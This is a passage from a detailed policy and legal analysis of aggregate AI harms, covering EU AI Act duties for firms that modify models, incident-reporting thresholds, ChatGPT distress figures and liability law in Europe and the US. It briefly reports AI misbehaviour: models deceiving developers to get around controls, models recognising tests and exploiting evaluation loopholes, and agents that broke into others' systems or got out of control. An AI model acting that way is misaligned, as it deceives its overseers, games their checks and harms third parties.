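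The comparison needs access to the unmodified model, which a developer may have withdrawn or changed. Hacker and Holweg therefore suggest a voluntary store of original models, and a second voluntary register in which modifiers describe their versions. They would also replace the choice between full provider duties and none with two levels. A firm making a substantial change would assess its risks in advance, in proportion to the change, while a firm making a minor one would keep a record of its own analysis. (They also discuss when modifiers should pay compensation, which is a separate question from who must comply with the Act.)

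Hacker and Holweg would require more of small firms than Williams and colleagues would. The two groups disagree partly about whether a small firm can judge the consequences of its own changes. Hacker and Holweg call the burden moderate, but Williams and colleagues doubt that modifiers always know enough about the original model.

Neither proposal would by itself reveal that products from different developers reject the same people. Comparing a model with its ancestor shows what a firm inherited and what it added, but not what its model shares with a competitor's. If modifiers ran the same tests and recorded each answer in the register, not just a score, outsiders could compare competitors' models too. That would go beyond what Hacker and Holweg propose.

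### How many firms build on someone else's model

Nobody has a good count of how many people and companies modify AI models. Williams and colleagues report that the model-sharing website Hugging Face held more than 900,000 models by early 2025, and that many seemed to be modified versions of others. This is a count of uploads, so it includes unused experiments and leaves out private versions inside companies.

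A Congressional inquiry gives some idea of how large companies use models made by others. In April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to Airbnb about its use of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in customer service. Airbnb's chief executive had called the model "fast and cheap". The committees also questioned Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). In July they extended the inquiry to DoorDash, which had passed some of its simpler AI work to Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing (Quartz, 2026).

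In a letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen of the two committees recognised that American companies, from start-ups to large technology firms, may choose Chinese open-weight models because they offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more customisation.

The chairmen were worried about national security rather than shared mistakes, and three well-known companies don't show how common the practice is. Their explanation for it would apply to almost any business, though. If many firms follow the same reasoning, they may end up building on the same few models, whose developers can't see what those firms do with them. Few of the products will be high-risk under the AI Act. The supplier of a customer-service assistant, for instance, normally has to do little more than tell people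 they are dealing with a machine and train its own staff.

### When everyone thinks the duty is someone else's

Firms themselves find it hard to work out their roles. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) describe two cases from their work as compliance professionals. In one, an IT company sold chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4 under a new name and did not know whether this made it a model provider. It was also struggling to get the documentation it wanted from OpenAI. It eventually decided that it was not a provider, because it had changed only the instructions and the documents that the chatbots used. Hacker and Holweg, however, argue that a company that brands a general-purpose model as its own should count as the provider, though they think a made-up name like "UnicornGPT" would avoid the problem.

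The other company, Unique AI, offers banks and insurers a platform for building AI agents. After taking legal advice, it concluded that for most clients it was only a distributor, because it did not alter the underlying models and ruled out high-risk uses. On this view, companies further up the supply chain keep the duties of a model provider.

Each company's conclusion may well be correct, but problems arise when a customer assumes that a supplier has taken care of legal compliance. In one hypothetical case, a bank's staff use a general platform to rank loan applicants, though the developer's and the platform's terms both forbid high-risk uses. The bank thinks it is only the deployer of a finished product, but by changing the purpose it has become the provider. Nobody has tested the system for lending, and neither supplier has to help the bank test it now.

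The one-third test determines only whether a modifier becomes the provider of a model, and doesn't exempt the modifier from other obligations. A firm that writes instructions for a chatbot to score CVs has used no training compute, but it is still likely to be the provider of a high-risk system. The test is also only an indication, so the Commission could decide that a much smaller modification had changed a model significantly.

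An investigator can also trace every duty correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In the hiring case, the developer may have supplied good documentation, the software companies may have tested their packages, and the employers may have overseen them properly, yet the same applicants get no interview anywhere. Supervision is divided in the same way. The AI Office supervises the model, but it normally supervises a product built on that model only if the same corporate group made both. National authorities supervise the independent software companies and the employers, so evidence of one shared problem could be spread across several countries, with no authority holding all of it.

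## Finding out who could detect the harm

An aggregate harm can go unnoticed even when every firm keeps good records. Detecting one requires evidence of how people use AI systems and of what happens to those people afterwards, and different organisations usually hold these two kinds of evidence.

### What each party can see

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts its own model | Requests, replies and customer accounts | What users do next, and how competitors' models behave |
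| Developer of an open-weight model | Download counts and public comments | Nearly all use, and private modified versions |
| Cloud host | Customers, computing time and bills | What the customer's software is for |
| Model repository | Uploads, downloads, and the base model an uploader names | Anything that happens after a download |
| Integrator | How its own product works and who buys it | Other integrators' products |
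| Deployer | Its own decisions and some of their results | Other deployers' decisions |
| Regulator | Documents, incident reports and answers to its questions | Problems that nobody reports and it hasn't asked about |

A developer that hosts its model is best placed to see how the model is used, but it seldom learns what happens afterwards. It may process a request to rank 50 CVs and never find out whom the employer interviewed. Some business customers' contracts also stop the developer from keeping their data.

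The developer of an open-weight model can't even see the requests users send to it. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one copy may serve a million customers while another is never run. A cloud host can see that a customer is using a lot of computing power, but would normally have to read the customer's private data to find out why.

In hiring, the integrator may be best placed to detect the harm. The screening company pymetrics held results for all its clients' applicants, so researchers could count the people its models rejected every time. A developer whose model ran inside several competing packages might in principle notice the same applicant in requests from different employers, but it would have to search its customers' confidential data and identify individuals.

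### Incidents that firms must report

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to any of the harms listed in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

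Providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities under the European Commission's *Article 73*. For recruitment software, this duty should matter only from December 2027, when the other high-risk rules start. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the AI Office under Article 55. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance covers only high-risk systems, so the most detailed deadlines for models are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice.

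| Rule | Event | Latest time to report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Widespread infringement, or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
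| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the Code, the time allowed for reporting starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider can begin with a short report, but must update it at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must also include related patterns from its monitoring, such as aggregate data on near misses. This information is useful, but the provider has to send it only when there is an incident to report.

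California and New York use a narrower term. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" under the RAISE Act:

- tampering with or stealing a model's parameters, if it results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

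Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes four similar categories. None of them fits software that keeps rejecting the same applicants. (A summary of SB 53 by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine leaves out deception and wrongly says that only large developers must report.)

SB 53's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below it, California may hear about incidents involving them only if the company or a member of the public chooses to report them. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary that anonymises and combines the details, but the reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests.

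### Why incident reports miss a change in a rate

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a normal year. If the chatbot raises the rate to 11, there will be 11,000 deaths instead of 10,000. The extra 1,000 deaths are about twenty times the casualty threshold in the American definitions of catastrophic risk.

The provider might not have to report any of these deaths. The Code requires a report if the provider establishes, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model led to a death. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, there is about a one in eleven chance that the chatbot made the difference in any one of them. A provider could investigate all 11,000 deaths in good faith and conclude that none meets the test. In practice, some conversations would point clearly to the chatbot, and the provider would have to report those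 deaths. Those reports would show that such deaths happen, but not how much the chatbot changed the overall death rate.

With complete records the rise would be obvious, because chance alone typically moves a total of 10,000 by only about 100. However, the records would have to show who used the chatbot as well as who died, and include similar people who did not use it. A sample would have to be enormous. For rare events, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, at the usual 5% significance level, needs roughly this many people in each group:

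n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.00010 and p₂ is 0.00011, so the study would have to follow about 16.5 million users and 16.5 million non-users for a year. An integrator with 10,000 users would expect one death a year without the chatbot's effect and 1.1 with it, so it could not detect the effect from its own figures.

One EU trigger, a "widespread infringement", covers more than single events. It is an act or omission that breaks EU law protecting individuals and harms, or is likely to harm, their collective interests across several member states. A recruitment package that unlawfully marks down older applicants in six countries might qualify. But if several companies' lawful products happen to reject the same people, there is no infringement to report. The trigger also applies only to high-risk systems, which excludes most ordinary chatbots.

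### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI has published figures that show how large a small percentage can be. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The service had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so:

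800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week

The company also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 to get a yearly total would overcount even more, because many of the same people may appear week after week.

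Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts appeared in about one ChatGPT message in 2,000. Only OpenAI could have made this count, because only OpenAI had the conversations. A doctor might have a few patients who use ChatGPT, and a coroner might find a conversation on a dead person's phone, but neither could work out the share of all users who show such signs. The incident rules would not have required OpenAI to publish the count, because expressing suicidal intent does not by itself make a user a victim of the model.

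OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. Suppose the true share is 0.15%, and a detector finds 90% of those users but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 1.08 million people correctly and 800,000 wrongly. If it wrongly flagged one in 100, it would raise about 8 million false alarms.

Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at night, and some may get help as a result. Any service with hundreds of millions of users would have many suicidal users, even if it had no effect on anyone. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know how similar people would have fared without the chatbot.

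The figures also don't show how often ChatGPT responds badly. OpenAI estimates that its safety changes cut the rate of undesirable responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but the post does not give the starting rate. If 1% of the 1.2 million people had been getting a bad response each week, a 65% cut would reduce the number from 12,000 to 4,200, while at 10% it would fall from 120,000 to 42,000.

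In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, 91% of the new model's responses met the company's standard, compared with 77% of its predecessor's. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce failures, so the remaining 9% is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. The standard is also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who judged responses on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

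OpenAI says that future measurements may not be directly comparable with these, because its methods will change. If a later figure is higher, outsiders may not be able to tell whether more users are in distress or the company has become better at finding them. (Lawsuits over individual deaths may bring out more evidence, one case at a time.)

### What outsiders can see now

OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies of how people use their chatbots, with software that sorts conversations by topic so that staff don't have to read them. These studies are among the largest sources of evidence on chatbot use, but each covers only one company's products, and that company decides what to measure and when to publish. A study of conversations can show that many people ask for career advice, but not whether they got better jobs.

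Incident databases cover many companies. One of the best known is the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Such databases rely heavily on news stories, so they are better at recording a chatbot's most shocking conversation than a small increase in loneliness. The European Commission wants the AI Act's reporting to match the OECD's framework where possible. National authorities must notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, which should eventually give it a large collection of reports from across the EU. These would help it recognise repeated failures, but they would still describe particular events, so they could miss harms that arise only from many deployments together.

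The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, studies what it calls societal resilience, which includes how AI affects people who rely on it emotionally. In a survey of about 2,000 British adults that it published in 2025, a third had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the previous year. A survey can include people who use several companies' products or run an open-weight model at home. But its results depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and most respondents could not say which model a product used.

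The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes an EU panel of 60 independent experts, which can alert the AI Office to problems. A simple majority of the panel must support an alert, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). Under *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, the experts must have reason to suspect that "a general-purpose AI model" poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The Commission may then investigate.

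This could work for harm from one very popular model. It is less suited to mistakes shared by several companies' models, because the panel might have to show that each model poses a risk of its own. The panel also does not regularly receive usage data, though it can ask the Commission to request information from a provider.

The Commission first used its power to demand information in August 2026. It asked some developers of the most advanced models, among other things, how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

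*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was seeking more detail about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

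Incident reporting seems to have worked reasonably well here. Officials quoted by Euronext said both companies told the Commission about the attacks before the public knew. Each attack had an identifiable victim, so the Commission knew what to ask about. It could probably use the same power to ask a developer how many European users show signs of emotional dependence, but only if an official already suspected a problem and could connect the question to the developer's duties on systemic risk.

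### Monitoring models after release

Providers that sign the Code of Practice already agree to monitor their models after release. The European Commission suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, watching public forums and software repositories, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Providers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They have to monitor the model inside their own products, but the Code does not require them to look inside products made by others.

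This monitoring is meant to find out whether a systemic risk is still acceptable. A developer that decides shared hiring errors are not a systemic risk therefore has little reason under the Code to look for them.

A regulator could instead ask the largest services for a few standard figures each quarter, such as the share of users who show signs of dependence. Each company would count on its own systems and send only totals, using common definitions so that the totals could be added together. Someone who used three chatbots would still appear three times. Companies could protect individuals by adding small random errors to the totals. An error of a few hundred would make little difference to a count of 1.2 million but would make the figures for a service with 1,000 users useless.

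Establishing cause would require much more personal information. Researchers could link conversations to medical or employment records, but people may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think a government researcher could read what they write. Those in most trouble might be the first to stop. Asking volunteers to share their data partly avoids this problem, but volunteers may not be typical users, and recruiting 33 million of them is unrealistic. More common outcomes are easier to study. If regular use of a chatbot raised the share of people who feel lonely from 20% to 22%, a study would need only about 6,500 people in each group to detect it.

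A developer can also test changes by giving a new version to a random selection of users first and comparing them with everyone else. This would show whether the new version leads to more signs of distress than the old one, without linking anyone's conversations to outside records. It would not show whether people would be better off without either version.

### Testing many models at once

Harms that come from several companies' models require a different approach, because a developer's logs don't contain its competitors' answers. A public body could give the same cases to many models, keep every answer and look for shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues did this on a small scale with résumés. Testing 1,000 commercial hiring products on 2,000 applications would produce 2 million ratings. There would be about 500,000 pairs of products to compare, but this takes little computation once the ratings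 are on file.

The hard part for a public body would be getting access to finished products. Testing only the base models would miss the instructions and fine-tuning that make those products behave differently, and software companies may not want the body to examine these. Products also change often, so the body would have to repeat the tests. It would need usage figures too, because an error shared by ten products matters far more if they have 80% of the market than if they have 1%.

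Models may not behave normally when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Sending realistic fictitious applications through employers' ordinary websites would make a test harder for models to recognise, but it would waste some recruiters' time and would need careful limits.

This work also needs people to do it. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 staff and that the Office set up a team to follow developments at the frontier, which they said was "nobody's job". That team might not study the combined effects of older and cheaper models.

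An easier improvement would be to add a question about the base model to the standard questionnaire for fundamental-rights assessments. Uuk notes that the Commission is accepting comments on the draft questionnaire until 15 January 2027, so there is still time to propose one. The Commission plans to turn the final version into an automated tool, which should make the answers easier to count.

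## Testing whether injured people could sue

A court can make a company pay for harm whether or not its model exceeds a compute threshold or anyone has reported an incident. To win, an injured person normally has to find someone to sue, show that this defendant's product or conduct fell below the legal standard, prove a loss that the law compensates, and show that the defendant's failure caused it. A claim about aggregate harm can fail at any of these steps.

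### The EU's new product liability law

The most far-reaching EU law here is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive. It imposes liability without fault, so a claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. It also settles an old argument by counting software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud.

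The new rules apply to products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026. (Many guides give "after 9 December", the original wording until the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May.) A chatbot released in November 2026 stays under the old rules unless an update or its own continued learning changes it so much that the law treats it as a new product.

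Each member state has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December, and many will be late. In late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany has since adopted its law, the first full revision of its product liability rules since 1989 (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

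The delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country that misses the deadline, claimants must rely on existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows.

### Finding someone to sue

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes another firm's general-purpose model, a third company builds the result into a wellbeing app, and the app persuades a user to stop taking essential medicine. The user ends up in hospital and could have a claim against all three firms.

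The app company is the product's manufacturer. The model's developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component, but it has a defence if the fault lay in the app's design or in the app company's instructions to the developer. The start-up is a manufacturer if it sells the modified model under its own name. It also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the model outside the developer's control and then supplied it to others, unless it proves that the defect was in a part it had not changed.

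Where product-safety rules set no threshold of their own, a change counts as "substantial" if it altered the product's performance or purpose in a way its maker had not foreseen, and also created or increased a hazard. Unlike the one-third compute test for model providers, this test could be met by a small amount of fine-tuning. Hacker and Holweg want a firm to become a manufacturer exactly when it becomes a provider under the AI Act. That would be simpler, but if courts used the compute test alone, hardly any modifier would count as a manufacturer.

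The manufacturer's "control" also matters. A manufacturer keeps control over modifications that it authorises and remains liable for defects they cause. A developer that sells fine-tuning on its own servers might therefore be liable for defects that its customers' fine-tuning causes. The developer would reply that it had only made modification possible, and the Directive's preamble supports a similar argument about connecting one product to another.

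Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside a commercial activity. Giving software away does not guarantee the exemption, because a company can do so for commercial reasons. It is uncertain how courts will treat a large company that publishes an open-weight model to attract customers for its other services. The claimant may not need to settle that question, because a firm that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer.

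These rules mostly do not cover organisations that only use AI. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. The adviser has not put a product on the market but is still liable under ordinary law for mistakes in the letters.

So injured people usually have someone to sue, and often several parties, but the original developer may be the hardest to hold liable. Hacker and Holweg argue that it generally can't be liable for risks that arise solely from how a customer uses the model, unless, for example, it failed to warn of known limitations. Many aggregate harms arise solely from customers' use. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, proposes basing liability on actual control over a model's capabilities, and lists "liability fragmentation" among the risks that fine-tuning creates.

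### Proving a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns safety rather than performance, so software that ranks applicants badly may not be defective.

Parts of the test suit aggregate harm well. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the one in question. AI agents that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination could therefore be defective. This reasoning applies more easily to agents that a single hospital runs side by side than to strangers' agents that interact on the internet.

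A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The lawmakers had life-sustaining medical devices in mind, but all the customers of a hosted model use the same product, so a finding for one might help the rest. Twenty fine-tuned versions of a model would be harder to describe as one series.

The Directive also helps the claimant get evidence. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose what it has, and even to compile new documents from it. A judge might, for instance, require a chatbot company to count how often its model gave a certain kind of answer. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and it can be made only to the defendant, because the Directive leaves evidence from third parties to national law. This is a serious gap for someone who complains that several companies'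 models make the same mistakes, because firms that are not in the case would hold some of the proof.

If the evidence is still thin, the court must sometimes presume what the claimant can't prove:

- It presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
- It presumes causation if the defect is established and typically leads to damage of that kind.
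- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. Some may also vary between countries, although the Directive is supposed to set a uniform standard. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts used less demanding terms for the difficulty a claimant must show. The presumption about safety rules will be of limited use against high-risk AI systems until December 2027, when the AI Act's requirements for many of them begin.

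A developer might argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, since no test of one model would show the harm. This defence is limited because the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, and it covers the whole period in which the developer controls the product. Once researchers publish evidence of a problem, the developer of a hosted model can't rely on what it knew at launch. Finland excludes this defence altogether, while Germany keeps it for most products.

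### Which losses count

Most claims about aggregate harm fail because the Directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It largely excludes property and data used for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological damage. Lost income counts when it results from one of these kinds of harm, as when an injured person cannot work.

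The European Parliament and Council decided that discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely economic loss should not by themselves create liability. An applicant whom every employer rejects has lost earnings and perhaps suffered discrimination, but neither is enough to create liability. Employers who missed out on hiring that applicant have no claim either. The same exclusion applies to AI agents that handle money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a firm that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people, whereas JPMorgan's customers bear the losses their agent makes.

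| Aggregate harm | Does the Directive cover the loss? | What else would stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' software rejects the same suitable people | No, unless someone becomes ill as a result | Bad ranking is not obviously a lack of safety |
| Pricing agents keep petrol expensive | No, drivers lose only money | Each agent may be working as its maker intended |
| Trading agents set off a crash | No, investors lose only money | No single agent need be defective |
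| Agents interact, a hospital's systems fail and patients die | Yes | The claimant must show that the makers could have foreseen the interaction |
| Assistants gradually isolate many users | Only if a user suffers a medically recognised injury | Many other things can make a person lonely |

Time limits can also bar claims for slow harms. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the liable firm, and normally loses the right to sue ten years after the product came onto the market. The ten-year limit becomes 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear.

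Injured people can still sue under national rules on discrimination, contracts and negligence, but the Directive's presumptions don't apply to those claims.

### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that might have narrowed this gap. It would have made it easier to sue over a company's fault by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and letting courts presume a link between the fault and what the system did. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) quotes the directive's definition of a duty of care, which included protecting fundamental rights as well as life and property. A rejected applicant might have used the directive to obtain the software company's records, but would still have had to show that a particular firm was at fault.

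The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties supporting the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, split over the withdrawal in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called it "a big mistake". The Greens also want AI companies to be held responsible for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, parts of which are not yet in force.

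Kokalari's answer is weak on compensation, because regulatory duties do not compensate people who have lost money. Not everyone on the centre-right seems content, either. In an interview in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy, names the German conservative Axel Voss among the members who have spoken of gaps in the law.

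This debate began after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, exposing gaps in the law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new act to cover testing and development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such attacks have a victim and an identifiable culprit. A law written for them could give the rejected applicant no more help than current law does, unless it also covered discrimination or economic loss.

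### American courts and the supply chain

American product liability comes mainly from state law and court decisions, and judges have begun to apply it to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

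The judge also let a claim against Google proceed as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its model into the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the facts and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

The decision shows that a claim can be brought against a company further up the supply chain, but Google's alleged involvement was unusually close. A developer that sells standard access to 10,000 businesses can say that it didn't help design any of their products. The claimant would then have to show that the model itself was defective, and an aggregate harm may not involve a defect.

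*Mobley v. Workday* is much closer to the hiring example. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and that every employer turned him down. The employers made the final decisions, but in July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as their agent, since Mobley alleged that they had handed part of their screening to its software.

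In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age-discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Workday had told the court that its tools rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. The company denies that its software discriminates, and the order did not decide whether it does. Workday can ask the court to break up the group after the two sides exchange evidence.

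If the reasoning holds, one vendor could be held liable for a pattern that no single employer would notice. But Mobley alleges bias against protected groups, which might show up in each employer's own figures. The law he relies on would not help an applicant whom the software rejected everywhere because of an arbitrary error unrelated to age, race or disability. Suing would also be much harder if the employers had used ten vendors whose models happened to make the same decisions.

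Such an applicant could sue for negligence, but American courts usually refuse compensation for carelessness that causes only financial loss. If a claim gets past that obstacle, a company can't defend itself just by showing that the rest of its industry behaves the same way. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court found the omission unreasonable because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. A court might similarly find a developer unreasonable for never comparing its model's mistakes with those of its rivals' models, if the comparison would have cost little and the likely harm was serious.

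### Suits that don't depend on one victim

Public authorities can often sue without proving what happened to a particular person. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

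A state that sues a company over misleading statements can usually seek penalties and a change in behaviour without tracing each injury. Totals, such as the number of users in distress, could be useful evidence even though they don't identify whom the product harmed. But the case depends on what one company told the public, so it would be harder to sue a developer that made no promises, or a group of developers whose products do harm only in combination.

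On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to stop development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Their claim relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity.

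This suit is forward-looking and names several developers together, both of which are rare in liability law. It faces a considerable hurdle, because private parties who use that law must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. Even if it succeeded, existing models would stay in use.

### Many contributors, and no clear cause

A claim about many deployments can fail even when causation, the element people most often expect to defeat it, is easy to show. If five employers reject an applicant, each rejection is a necessary cause of the applicant's total exclusion, because an interview with any one of them would have prevented it. But the applicant has suffered no legal wrong, because employers do not have to interview every suitable applicant and vendors do not have to make different mistakes from their competitors.

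The EU Directive also favors claimants when several firms have contributed to one injury. If each firm is liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them, and the firms then divide the cost among themselves. A company can't reduce what it owes by showing that a third party also contributed. But these rules help only after the claimant has shown that at least one product was defective and caused the injury.

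The real difficulty comes when a product slightly raises the rate of something that already happens. If it multiplies the risk by r, and nothing else distinguishes the cases, the chance that it caused any one of them is:

probability of causation = (r − 1) ÷ r

In the earlier example of a chatbot that raises suicides among its users from 10,000 to 11,000 a year, r is 1.1 and the probability that the chatbot caused a given suicide is about 9%. A claimant who must show that causation is more likely than not needs a probability above 50%, so the product must more than double the risk.

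Suppose compensation is €1 million per death. The chatbot caused 1,000 of the 11,000 deaths, so the right total is €1 billion. If every family has to prove its own case from the statistics alone, they all lose and the company pays nothing. If courts presume causation for all 11,000, the company pays €11 billion. The Directive's presumptions could produce either result. A court might find that suicide is typical of the defect and presume causation, or it might accept the same statistics as rebutting that presumption.

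Paying every family one-eleventh of its loss would produce the right total. The Dutch Supreme Court accepted this kind of compromise in *Nefalit v. Karamus* (2006), where a worker's lung cancer might have come from asbestos or from smoking, and the employer had to pay 55% of the damages. Most courts have allowed such solutions in only a few kinds of case.

#### Market-share liability

California's Supreme Court dealt with another kind of uncertainty in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed tumours. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and after so many years she could not tell which had supplied her mother. The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved it could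 not have made the pills her mother took.

With damages of $1 million, a company that had sold 30% of the drug would owe $300,000. The rule is unfair to a company in any one case, but over thousands of cases each company should pay for roughly the harm it caused.

This rule seems a poor fit for AI. A job applicant seldom knows which model an employer used, but a court can usually find out from the records of the employer and its supplier. Models also differ from one another more than pills made to one formula do, and courts have mostly refused to extend the rule to varied products such as guns.

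More fundamentally, *Sindell* rests on the assumption that one unknown company caused the whole injury. In an aggregate harm, the companies involved may all be known, and the injury comes from their combined effects. Market share could be a sensible way to divide damages once a court had found them all liable, but the case provides no basis for finding them liable. It also doesn't help with the chatbot, where the maker is known but it is unclear whether the product had any effect on the person who died.

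#### Public nuisance

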